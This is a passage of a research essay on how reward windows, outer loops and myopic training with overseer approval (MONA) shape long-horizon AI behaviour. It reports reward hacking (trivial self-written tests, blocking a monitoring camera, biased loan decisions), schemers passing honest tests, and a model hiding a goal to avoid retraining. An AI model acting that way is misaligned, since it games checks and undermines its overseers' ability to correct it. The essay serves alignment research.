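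Simple arithmetic supports this when researchers choose among finished training runs. Suppose the inner loop is so effective that only one run in a thousand still cooperates at the end. A researcher then has a 2% chance of finding a cooperative model among 20 runs, and a 63% chance among 1,000. PBT doesn't face this limit, because it starts copying cooperative learners before the inner loop has made them rare. A company comes closer to PBT if it repeatedly picks its best model and trains the next one from that model's parameters, though it would usually select much less often than PBT does.

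Even strong selection favours foresight only if it measures the effects a model has had on its environment. If researchers test every model in a fresh environment, having improved its old one doesn't raise a model's score. If they instead measure a recommender's accuracy on its own audience after several months, the result includes any change the recommender has made to that audience.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that past discussions have paid too little attention to how companies test models before release and change the training when they dislike the results. These tests can work against the incentives of training. In an "honest test", for example, developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that cares only about reward accepts, even if it knows that developers will then try to train the tendency away, while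 an AI that wants to keep its influence after release refuses.

Developers use such tests to find well-behaved models, but a far-sighted schemer could pass them too, so rejecting the reward-seekers could leave a larger share of schemers. The post bases this on an argument about incentives and includes no experiment that measures how strong the selection is.

The effect of a weak outer loop also depends on what the inner loop is doing. In Krueger and colleagues' dilemma, the inner loop steadily pushes towards defection, and the outer loop has to overcome that push. In their variant where cooperating does not reduce immediate reward, the push is absent, and even slight selection could decide the outcome. Carlsmith's dismissal is therefore most convincing when far-sighted behaviour lowers reward during training. It is less convincing for a schemer that gets as much reward as an honest model,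 because gradient descent then has no difference in reward to act on. Carlsmith's *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming* calls for formal work on which time horizons different training processes directly reward.

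## Outer policy gradients that count the effects of learning

Population-based training favours cooperation by copying learners that have already benefited from it. An outer policy gradient can have a similar effect by calculating a gradient over a long stretch of learning, which it treats as a single episode. An early action can then get credit for rewards that arrive several updates later. Much of the research concerns games in which the other players are learning too.

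### The term a naive gradient lacks

Suppose two players with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ play many episodes, and let $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ be player 1's expected return in one of them. A naive learner treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment, so player 1 would follow the gradient

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

But player 2 updates its policy between episodes, and player 1's behaviour affects the data it learns from. Let $\theta_2^{(m)}$ be player 2's parameters in episode $m$. An outer objective adds up player 1's returns over $M$ episodes while these parameters change:

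$$J_{\text{outer}}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}V_1\big(\theta_1,\theta_2^{(m)}\big)$$

After the first episode, $\theta_2^{(m)}$ depends on $\theta_1$, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla J_{\text{outer}}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\sum_{m=2}^{M}\Big(\frac{\partial\theta_2^{(m)}}{\partial\theta_1}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$$

The naive gradient lacks the second sum, whose terms each combine player 1's influence on what player 2 learns with the effect of that learning on player 1's return. Similarly, the one-step thermostat did not account for its effect on later temperatures.

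### Why naive learners defect

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players play the game repeatedly and can respond to what happened in the previous round. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these rewards:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | −1 | −3 |
| Player defects | 0 | −2 |

Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The discount factor was 0.96, so each update counted later rounds of the same episode almost in full.

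Naive learners still learned to defect, averaging −1.98 per round, close to the −2 of mutual defection. Cooperating increases a player's return only if it makes the other player cooperate sufficiently more. If the other player responds only to the last action, its probability of cooperating must rise by more than $1/(2\times0.96)$, or about 0.52. A randomly initialised player has no general tendency to reward cooperation, so naive learners usually start moving towards defection.

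Against a player that already used tit-for-tat, which copies the other's last action, a naive learner would learn to cooperate. But a naive learner has little reason to adopt tit-for-tat itself. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability $q$ after the other defects and $q+k$ after the other cooperates, so that $k$ measures how strongly it reciprocates. If player 2 cooperates with a fixed probability $y$, the average rewards per round are

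$$V_1=-2-(q+ky)+2y,\qquad V_2=-2-y+2(q+ky)$$

The slope of $V_1$ in $k$ is $-y$, so following the naive gradient makes player 1 reciprocate less. The slope of $V_2$ in $y$ is $2k-1$, so player 2 would learn to cooperate if $k$ were above one half. Player 1 would gain from that cooperation, but the naive gradient ignores this gain because it comes only after player 2's update.

### Looking one update ahead

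Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), adds the missing term for a single update. It assumes that player 2 takes one naive gradient step with learning rate $\eta$. With a learning rate of $\delta$ for player 1, the change in $\theta_1$ is

$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

If the probabilities in the example are themselves the parameters, LOLA changes the push on $k$ from $-y$ to $-y+2\eta(2-k)$. With $y=0.5$ and $k=0$, this is $-0.5+4\eta$, which favours reciprocity once $\eta$ exceeds 1/8. The push on $q$ remains −1 because cooperating regardless of what player 2 does gives player 2 no reason to change, so LOLA still discourages unconditional cooperation.

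A longer outer window makes slower learning count too. With the same starting values, the gradient of the sum over $M$ episodes favours reciprocity if

$$\eta>\frac{1}{5(M-1)}$$

Player 2's learning rate must exceed 0.2 when the window covers two episodes but only 0.02 when it covers eleven. (The two-episode threshold is higher than LOLA's because the sum also includes the first episode, before player 2 has learned anything.)

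When exact derivatives aren't available, LOLA can estimate the mixed derivative of $V_2$ by multiplying player 2's return by both players' scores. Like REINFORCE's estimate of an ordinary gradient, this estimate is correct on average. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 per round with exact gradients and −1.17 with sampled ones, close to the −1 of mutual cooperation. Most of them learned tit-for-tat.

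Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins taken by LOLA learners were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when LOLA learners had to infer the other player's parameters from its behaviour.

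LOLA assumes that the other player is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA learners play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls this inconsistent, because each learner expects to influence the other without adapting in return. In the game of Chicken, each player gains a little by driving straight at an opponent who swerves, but both lose 100 if neither swerves. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found that LOLA learners tried to force each other to swerve and averaged −85.96, while pairs of naive learners averaged about zero.

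### Shaping another learner over 100 episodes

Lu and colleagues also object that LOLA anticipates only the next update. Their method, M-FOS, treats each episode as one step of a larger game. At each step, it chooses the policy for the next episode and receives that episode's return as its reward. In the matrix games, it maximised its total return over 100 episodes without needing the other player's learning rule or derivatives. The table gives average rewards per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

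| Players | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat, which teaches the learner to cooperate. It then alternates between defecting and a form of extortion, in which cooperating is still the learner's best response but most of the benefit goes to M-FOS. The learner changes too slowly to protect itself and ends up with less than it would get from mutual defection.

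The longer window doesn't explain all of M-FOS's advantage. Lu and colleagues also tested a method that optimised only its starting parameters, for performance over 100 episodes, and then learned naively. It averaged −1.25 against a naive learner, barely better than LOLA. M-FOS can also change its policy freely after every episode, which lets it exploit an opponent it has trained to cooperate. Its success against LOLA depended on the outer optimiser. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best policies, produced the scores in the table, but with PPO both players averaged about −1.

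### Credit across episodes and parallel games

Lu and colleagues calculated returns exactly in the prisoner's dilemma. A player that learns from sampled play usually updates on a batch of games, which makes credit harder to assign. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues derived COALA-PG, an unbiased policy gradient for this case, in *Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (2025).

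A learning-aware player plays $B$ games in parallel against copies of a naive player. After each episode of $T$ steps, the naive player updates its policy using all $B$ games. The learning-aware player keeps its parameters fixed for $M$ episodes, but its policy is a recurrent network that remembers earlier episodes, so it can adjust its behaviour as the naive player learns.

Let $e_{b,l}$ be the score of its action at step $l$ of game $b$, counting steps across all $M$ episodes. Let $G_{b,l}$ be its reward from that step to the end of the current episode, and $F_{b',l}$ its total reward in later episodes of game $b'$. The gradient is

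$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l=1}^{MT}e_{b,l}\,\frac1B\left(G_{b,l}+\sum_{b'=1}^{B}F_{b',l}\right)\right]$$

This is REINFORCE with undiscounted reward-to-go and a window of $M$ episodes. An action gets credit for later rewards in every parallel game because it can affect the naive player's update, which changes how that player behaves in all of them. Within the current episode, the action can affect only its own game.

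For example, suppose there are 16 games, and cooperating lowers the learning-aware player's reward by 1 in the current episode. Cooperating also changes the naive player's update, which raises the learning-aware player's later reward by 0.1 in each game. The later gain totals 1.6, which is more than the 1 lost, so the gradient should favour cooperating.

| Method | Calculation | Credit for cooperating |
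|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | (−1 + 1.6) / 16 | +0.04 |
| Policy gradient that treats the games separately | (−1 + 0.1) / 16 | −0.06 |
| M-FOS update | −1 + 1.6 / 16 | −0.90 |

A gradient that treats the games separately leaves out the benefit in the other fifteen. The M-FOS update includes that benefit but gives the current episode sixteen times too much weight. A method whose window includes every relevant reward can therefore still favour the wrong action if it weights those rewards incorrectly.

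### When learning-aware players cooperate

In Meulemans and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave each 0. A player that defected against a cooperator got 2, while the cooperator lost 1. The researchers ran 16 games in parallel and used a window of 20 episodes with 10 rounds each. An action at the start could therefore receive credit from all 200 rounds of its own game and from the last 190 rounds of each of the other 15 games.

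When trained only against naive learners, COALA-PG earned considerably more reward than M-FOS and the policy gradient that treated games separately. It encouraged the naive players to cooperate in the early episodes and exploited them towards the end. A fixed window favours this behaviour because, as the window runs out, fewer episodes remain in which the agent could benefit from teaching the other player.

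The researchers also trained groups of four learning-aware players, which faced a naive opponent three-quarters of the time and one another the rest of the time. With COALA-PG, they learned to cooperate with one another while still extorting the naive players. With the other two methods, they ended up defecting.

Removing the naive learners made the COALA-PG players defect too. Learning-aware players update only after the full 20 episodes, so when two of them play each other, neither policy changes during those episodes. Naive opponents do learn during them, which gives a learning-aware player an incentive to reciprocate, initially by extortion. When two extortionists meet, each does better by becoming more cooperative. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that this also explains Lu and colleagues' training schedule, which began with naive opponents and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS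 players.

The results were similar in CleanUp-lite, a game in which two players collect apples that grow only if someone keeps a nearby river clean. A player can leave the cleaning to the other, and either can temporarily freeze its opponent. COALA-PG players trained against naive learners over 100 episodes of 64 steps got their opponents to do more of the cleaning and to freeze them less often. In mixed groups, with a window of only five episodes, COALA-PG players shared the cleaning more fairly and earned more together than players trained with the other methods.

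### Hidden gifts

A learner may not see another player's helpful action. Malenfant and Richards (2026) studied this in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using two agents that each have a locked door but share one key. An agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent gets another 1 when both doors are open. For both doors to open, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. Agents see only the nine grid squares around them, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other has used it and left it there.

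Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, including PPO variants and methods designed for groups of agents, and all nine earned the shared reward less often than agents acting at random. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't solve the problem. When agents also received their own previous action, the ordinary policy-gradient agents began to succeed, though their results varied widely. Three other methods given the same information still failed.

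The shared reward arrives in the same episode as the dropped key, so a policy gradient can credit the drop, and short episodes don't explain this failure. But dropping the key earns the reward only if the other agent then finds the key and opens its door. If the other agent does so 2% of the time, dropping the key adds only 0.02 to the expected return, and that amount changes as the other agent learns.

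Malenfant and Richards added a term to the policy gradient to account for that learning. For agents 1 and 2, it has the form

$$\Psi\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}J_c$$

where $J_c$ is the expected shared reward and $\Psi$ is the reciprocal of an average log-probability of an action. Like LOLA's extra term, it contains a mixed derivative. A simpler version, called self-correction, uses only the agent's own policy, so it needs no access to the other agent's parameters. It does require the designer to separate shared rewards from individual ones.

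In training runs of about 26,000 episodes, the success rate varied less with both versions than with ordinary policy gradients, and it was most stable with self-correction. Two versions of LOLA ended with similar median success rates but were less stable during training.

The derivation is weaker than these results because it moves a derivative from the log-probability to the reward, which isn't valid in general. The term is therefore best regarded as a heuristic. Self-correction uses nothing from the other agent's policy, so its success doesn't show that agents need to model one another's learning.

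### The outer loop has a window too

An outer loop can be short-sighted for the same reason as the learner inside it. If it evaluates a learning rule on the first 100 updates, a benefit that appears after 1,000 updates can't affect which rule it selects. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem in supervised learning, with an outer loop that chose the learning rate.

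A simplified version of their problem has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and a loss of $\tfrac12(x^2+0.01y^2)$. Each update multiplies $x$ by $1-\alpha$ and adds noise with variance $\alpha^2$. It also multiplies $y$ by $1-0.01\alpha$, without noise. If $x$ starts at 1 and $y$ at 10, each contributes 0.5 to the initial loss.

An outer loop that looks one step ahead soon settles on a small $\alpha$, because this quickly reduces the noise in $x$. But with a small $\alpha$, $y$ hardly moves. The alternative is to keep $\alpha$ at 1 for 200 steps and then lower it through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on for another 50. The expected loss is as follows.

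| Learning rate | After 1 step | After 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen one step ahead | 0.75 | about 0.43 |
| High for 200 steps, then falling | 0.99 | about 0.02 |

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,000 parameters. After 250 steps, the expected loss was 63.86 when they chose each step's learning rate and momentum to minimise the loss immediately after that step, and 4.25 when they optimised the whole schedule for the final loss. Even the best fixed settings did better than optimising one step at a time, with a loss of 42.19.

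They also trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits for 20,000 steps. The schedule chosen to do well after 100 steps gave a final training loss more than a thousand times larger than that of the schedule chosen for all 20,000. The difference in classification errors was smaller, but the 100-step schedule still left the network badly undertrained.

In the simplified problems, this bias requires both noise and parameters that affect the loss to very different degrees. Without noise, or when all directions are equally steep and noisy, looking one step ahead gives the best schedule. Ignoring the noise didn't help in neural networks: when Wu and colleagues planned each stretch of training using a single batch of data, the outer loop set learning rates so high that training became unstable.

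### Truncated gradients in learned update rules

An outer loop can also learn the inner update rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) trained a network that determines how learners update their policies and predictions. The stated objective was each learner's expected return at the end of its lifetime, after $N$ updates. The exact gradient traces the rule's effect through all $N$ updates, which takes too much memory, so the paper used a sliding window of $K < N$ updates and measured the return at the end of each window.

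The actual outer window was therefore shorter than the stated objective implied. The learned rule still outperformed a standard actor-critic method in most of the simple training environments, and it could train agents to play some Atari games that were not used in its own training. Its learned predictions resembled a value function and let a learner account for later rewards even though it updated its policy every 20 steps. These predictions lengthen the inner learner's reward window, but they don't help the outer loop account for effects that appear more than $K$ updates later.

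*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* reports that a short outer window gives strongly biased gradients, while lengthening it can make them enormous.

### Correcting the outer gradient

Even without truncation, many outer gradients leave out an effect of learning. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, analysed an outer loop that tunes settings $\phi$, such as a learning rate, to maximise total return over a series of policies. Let $\theta^{(k)}$ be the policy's parameters after $k$ updates, $D_j$ the batch of experience used in the update from $\theta^{(j)}$, and $\tau_k$ a new episode with return $R_k$. The contribution of policy $k$ to the exact gradient is

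$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_k\left(\frac{\partial\theta^{(k)}}{\partial\phi}\nabla\log p(\tau_k\mid\theta^{(k)})+\sum_{j<k}\frac{\partial\theta^{(j)}}{\partial\phi}\nabla\log p(D_j\mid\theta^{(j)})\right)\right]$$

The first term measures how the settings change policy $k$, treating the earlier experience as fixed. The sum, called the sampling correction, accounts for how the settings changed that experience. For example, a lower early learning rate may keep a learner exploring longer and so give later updates better data. Most methods, including Oh and colleagues', omit this correction.

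Vuorio and colleagues tested the correction on REINFORCE learners choosing between options with unknown rewards. The outer loop tuned one learning rate for early training and another for later. With the correction and no truncation, the outer loop found the same local optimum as a slower method known to be unbiased. Without the correction, it moved away from that optimum even when it started nearby.

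However, the correction adds scores from every episode in every earlier batch, so larger inner batches make it noisier. In the same learning-rate task, the full unbiased estimate had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than that of an uncorrected one-update estimate. Giving the correction less weight reduces the noise but introduces some bias, much as discounting does for distant rewards.

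Another option is an evolution strategy, which here compares whole training runs with different settings. It doesn't need the correction, and its variance grows more slowly with the length of training, but the researchers couldn't make it learn stably. They concluded that none of the estimators they tested was good enough for training complex learning rules.

### Whether longer outer windows help

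In Vuorio and colleagues' tests, longer windows usually reduced bias. They also tested an outer loop in a grid world where the rewards of two objects swapped every 6,400 steps. How good a solution the loop found depended largely on the length of its window. The sampling correction seemed to help with short windows but made learning very slow with long ones.

When the other players also learn, a longer window can lead to less cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues varied how many updates an improved version of LOLA looked ahead in the prisoner's dilemma. Both players learned to cooperate when it looked ahead only a few updates, but when it looked ahead many, each tried to extort the other and both earned little.

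Their explanation is that LOLA predicts the other player's learning by simulating a naive learner that starts from that player's current parameters. After a few updates, the simulated learner still resembles the real player, so LOLA also learns how to respond to that player as it is. After twenty updates, the simulated learner has moved too far from the real player, and LOLA learns to exploit a naive learner that it isn't facing. Adding the ordinary naive gradient back to the update improved the results.

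M-FOS performed well across 100 episodes against naive learners because it trained against how they actually learned. A longer window therefore helps most when the outer loop observes the learning it is meant to influence instead of predicting it, since prediction errors can grow with each simulated update. But observing many updates is slow and gives noisy gradients. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2025) still lists optimisation over long training runs as an open problem.

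## Far-sighted behaviour from short-window training

Outer loops encourage far-sighted behaviour by counting rewards over a longer stretch of training. A designer can get a similar effect without lengthening any window by having someone forecast how useful an action will be later, then adding that forecast to the immediate reward. A short window only limits which rewards enter the update, so a policy can still plan beyond it and may come to pursue long-term goals that its designer never intended.

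### Forecasts in place of later rewards

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns forecasting into a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want by combining steps that only work together. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits early steps with later reward, so it can find such a combination even if no human understands it.

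MONA credits an action $a$ in situation $x$ only with

$$r^I(x,a)+r^A(x,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. In REINFORCE, this sum would multiply the action's score. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, but it mustn't wait to see what the action leads to.

The dilemma with a past self shows the effect. Cooperating there costs 1/2 now and brings 1 in the next round, and one-step REINFORCE learns to defect. If an overseer adds an approval of $v$ whenever the learner cooperates, the average push towards cooperation becomes

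$$\big(v-\tfrac12\big)\,p(1-p)$$

With an accurate forecast, $v=1$, this equals the push from an undiscounted update. Any forecast above 1/2 gives the right direction, so the overseer can underestimate the benefit by almost half. But if the overseer sees no benefit in cooperating, the learner defects, however large the later reward is. MONA relies on this to block hacks that the overseer doesn't understand.

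A one-step learner can be as far-sighted as any other if the approval added to its reward forecasts later return well. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval equals the later return expected under an optimal policy, choosing the action with the highest sum of reward and approval at each step is also optimal. If the approval equals the later return expected under an expert's policy, the learner does at least as well as the expert in every situation. The sum is then the expert's action value, which is the expected return from taking one action and following the expert's policy afterwards. Choosing the action with the highest value at each step can beat the expert, while perfect imitation can only match it.

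### What the incentive theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues also proved a theorem about what a learner has an incentive to control, meaning anything it could score higher by setting directly. For each action, a MONA learner has an incentive to control the action's immediate result, its immediate reward and its approval, but no later situation or reward. An ordinary learner has an incentive to control all the later ones too.

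The proof uses the same causal reasoning as the earlier test for any training set-up. There is an incentive to influence something when a causal chain runs from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. MONA doesn't count later rewards, so no such chain passes through later events.

Even when the theorem holds, the learner still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model might carry out a multi-step hack that training never encouraged, for instance because its developers gave it a character inclined to do so.

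### Writing tests and then passing them

In the main experiment with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for a solution, then writes the solution in a second step. Another language model rates the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions don't mention how much of the problem the tests cover. The reward for the solution depends on how many of the first model's own tests it passes, with a small penalty for long code.

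Both training methods used the same rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the tests with the reward for the solution, whereas MONA credited each step only with its own reward. The reward for the tests was weighted a tenth as heavily as the reward for the solution, so an ordinary learner could get more total reward by writing worse tests if they made it much easier for the solution to pass.

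Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds and judged the solutions on high-quality tests that neither method used in training. Ordinary training earned more reward than MONA, but its solutions did badly on these tests, and MONA's did better. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its solution returned the list unchanged.

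The comparison isolates the effect of the window well, but the result also depends on how the overseer rates tests. Filan asked David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, why the one-step learner didn't write trivial tests too, since these are correct and easy to write. Lindner replied that MONA would give it no reason to prefer them, and that the rating model probably scored fuller tests higher despite its instructions. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. If both kinds of test were rated equally, the average one-step update would favour neither, and the outcome would depend largely on which kind the model tended to write at the start. That starting point was unusual, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

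In a second experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary training produced a model whose decisions depended on applicants' nationality, which it was supposed to ignore. Training with MONA did not produce this dependence.

### A window that is too short, right or too long

A small grid world shows how behaviour changes as the reward window grows. An agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Blocking the camera earns nearly 2 instead of nearly 1 but takes extra steps, so the advantage appears only in a longer window.

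Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, which calculates the best action for a chosen number of steps ahead, so sampling noise played no part. The approval came from a policy that does the task as intended. With perfect approval, agents that looked one step ahead behaved as intended, while agents that looked far ahead blocked the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, agents with a short window often failed to push any box in. Agents with a medium window behaved as intended, and agents with a long window again blocked the camera.

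With no approval, the agent needed a longer window to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very inaccurate approval. This would make sense if random errors in the approval sometimes favour the hack. When blocking the camera took more boxes, hacking began only at longer windows.

They also trained neural-network policies with PPO. Over ten runs each, ordinary PPO learned to block the camera and MONA learned the intended behaviour. When they started MONA from a policy that always hacked, it unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it had needed to learn the task from scratch. This rules out the explanation that MONA only keeps the learner from discovering the hack.

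A later extension did not settle how well this works with a realistic overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal approval with classifiers trained on examples of intended and hacked behaviour. The first two rows below come from the original team's saved PPO results, which Heath re-analysed without repeating the full training. The last row is Heath's best run with a learned overseer.

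| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath's agent mostly failed at the task, and an agent that can't push one box into the hole is unlikely to cheat by using two. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might improve the intended behaviour or bring the hacking back.

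### When the forecast lets the hack back in

Farquhar and colleagues tested a variant of the loan task in which a frozen model, one that no longer learned, finished the task in simulation after the learner's first step. The frozen model's decision determined the approval for that step. The learner could no longer gain by cooperating with its own later self, but it learned first steps that influenced the frozen model, and the decisions depended on nationality again. The learner's reward window was still one step long, but the approval for that step now included the later reward from the simulation.

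How the overseer forms its approval therefore matters as much as the reward window. Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways of doing this roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer judges an action | What training can still encourage |
|---|---|
| Predicts how much it would help if the overseer finished the task | Misleading the overseer within one step |
| Predicts how much it would help if the AI carried on | The same, with more room for plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
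| Asks a prediction market or a research team | Hacks that the forecasters foresee but don't report |
| Finishes the task in a simulation | Nudging the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulation | Any hack that works in the simulation |
| Lets the AI finish the task in reality | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning encourages |

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had anticipated this problem in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). Ngo argued that to train a highly capable system one action at a time, an overseer has to predict the consequences of its actions, and that this brings back the incentives a short window was meant to remove. Any approval function can also be matched by an ordinary reward. If $x'$ is the next situation, define

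$$R(x,a,x')=r^A(x,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}r^A(x',a')$$

Then $r^A$ is the action value of the best policy for the reward $R$, so a one-step learner trained on $r^A$ and a long-window learner trained on $R$ have the same best policy. A model that plans ahead may also be the best at predicting what an overseer who plans ahead will approve.

In Ngo's example, a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. The overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining how the book will continue, and the imagined propaganda makes the overseer approve of the paragraph more. That extra approval strengthens the plan, even though the reward window covers only one paragraph.

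Filan put this argument to Lindner, who agreed that such a policy could be optimal under MONA but thought training was much less likely to find it. The first step of a hack usually looks odd, so it tends to get less approval than an honest step. For the hack to become more common, its first step would have to earn at least as much approval as the alternatives before any later reward could help.

Filan then said that trouble would come from an overseer who foresees an action's high reward but not the bad means of getting it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the action because of it, and one who also sees the bad means will reject it. An overseer of the dangerous kind might approve of setting up a company because it will make a profit, without being able to tell that it will do so dishonestly. Lindner thought this combination unlikely for a person thinking a plan through,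 but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

The loan variant supports Ngo's view when approval is based on simulated outcomes, and the test-writing experiment supports Lindner's when approval is based on an overseer's own judgement. Neither experiment tested the case Ngo mainly considered, in which a highly capable model has an even more intelligent overseer that predicts the model's plans in detail.

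### Windows of several steps

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a compromise called M-step myopia. Each action gets credit for the actual rewards from $M$ steps, plus the overseer's approval at the end of them. At $M=1$ this is MONA, and when $M$ covers the whole episode it is ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike discounting, M-step myopia gives no direct weight to rewards after the $M$ steps.

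Those rewards can still have an indirect effect, because each later action has its own window, which reaches further. Suppose $M=2$ and there is no approval. At step 2, the learner can take a reward of 1 immediately or wait and get 10 at step 3. Both rewards fall within the window for step 2, so it learns to wait. At step 1, it can give up 0.5 of reward to remove the option of waiting.

| Choice at step 1 | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Credit for step 1 | Reward at step 3 |
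|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the option | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Keep the option | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The update for step 1 favours giving up some reward to prevent the wait, although this reduces the total reward from 10 to 0.5. The reward at step 3 is outside step 1's window, but it changed what the policy does at step 2, which changed the credit for step 1. Farquhar and colleagues say this coupling is hard to predict but probably less harmful than optimising directly for distant rewards.

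Lengthening the window doesn't always increase the total reward. In one of the paper's examples, a one-step learner happens to take a path worth 91, while a two-step learner takes one worth −91. A learner can also find a hack longer than its window if the preparation happens to pay off within the window, so the paper has no general proof that a short window rules out long hacks.

### What MONA gives up

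MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the test-writing task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with the penalty for long code. Flattering a user in a single reply is another one-step hack. Lindner expects one-step hacks to be easier to detect than those spread over many steps. He suggests making each step as long as possible without giving the model time to do serious harm or set up a plan that people couldn't undo.

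MONA's other drawback is weaker performance, since the learner misses good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a mistake but that turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found it. Filan thought strong players understood the move fairly soon after seeing it, and proposed training a Go program one move at a time on a good amateur's judgement to measure how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner expects MONA to do much better than its overseers in some fields because, for example, judging a research proposal is much easier than thinking of one.

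In 2025, the team considered MONA probably unnecessary for current AI systems. Lindner noted that training chatbots on human ratings already resembles MONA, because developers typically optimise one response at a time. MONA would differ more from usual training for agents on long tasks, where a developer might judge an agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

### Other routes to long-term behaviour

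MONA deliberately puts forecasts of the future into the reward. *Non-myopia stories* lists six ways a model trained with a short window might start to pursue long-term goals without anyone intending it. Its main example is an AI that gets a reward each evening for the stamps it collected that day.

| Route | Example | Needs a longer window? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The model plays a business leader with long-term plans | No |
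| Simplicity | "Collect stamps" is a simpler goal than "collect stamps until 11:59 pm today" | No |
| Meta-learning | An outer loop copies the collectors with the best long-run results | Yes, in the outer loop |
| Trade | Someone offers stamps today if the collector ensures a payment tomorrow | No |
| Forecasts in the reward | A programmer rates a new feature by how many users it will attract | No |
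| Hiding a goal | A collector that wants only blue stamps collects every colour so that training won't change it | No |

Five of the six therefore don't require a flaw in the reward window. They differ in whether the one-step update strengthens the long-term behaviour, has no effect on it or works against it.

Training directly strengthens far-sighted behaviour when the reward depends on a forecast. A model that learns to simulate how a feature will affect user numbers can predict the programmer's rating, so training rewards the simulation. In the stamp trade, training likewise rewards the collector for arranging tomorrow's payment if it has to do so before it gets today's stamps. A collector might also help tomorrow's collector because it believes yesterday's collector helped it, but training works against this, as it does against refraining in the button example.

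Imitation and simplicity depend on how often long-term and short-term goals conflict during training. Suppose the collector acts on a long-term goal with probability $q$, set by a single sigmoid parameter, and otherwise on a short-term one. On a fraction $f$ of days, the long-term goal costs it $c$ stamps, and on all other days the two goals lead to the same actions. The average push on the parameter is then

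$$-f\,c\,q(1-q)$$

If the goals conflict on one day in a hundred, the push against the long-term goal is a hundred times weaker than if they conflict every day. If they never conflict, there is no push. More generally, when a change to the parameters affects behaviour only in situations that never occur in training, the score in that direction is always zero, so rewards cannot reinforce or discourage the change. The policy's behaviour in those situations then depends on its starting point and on how the network generalises from training.

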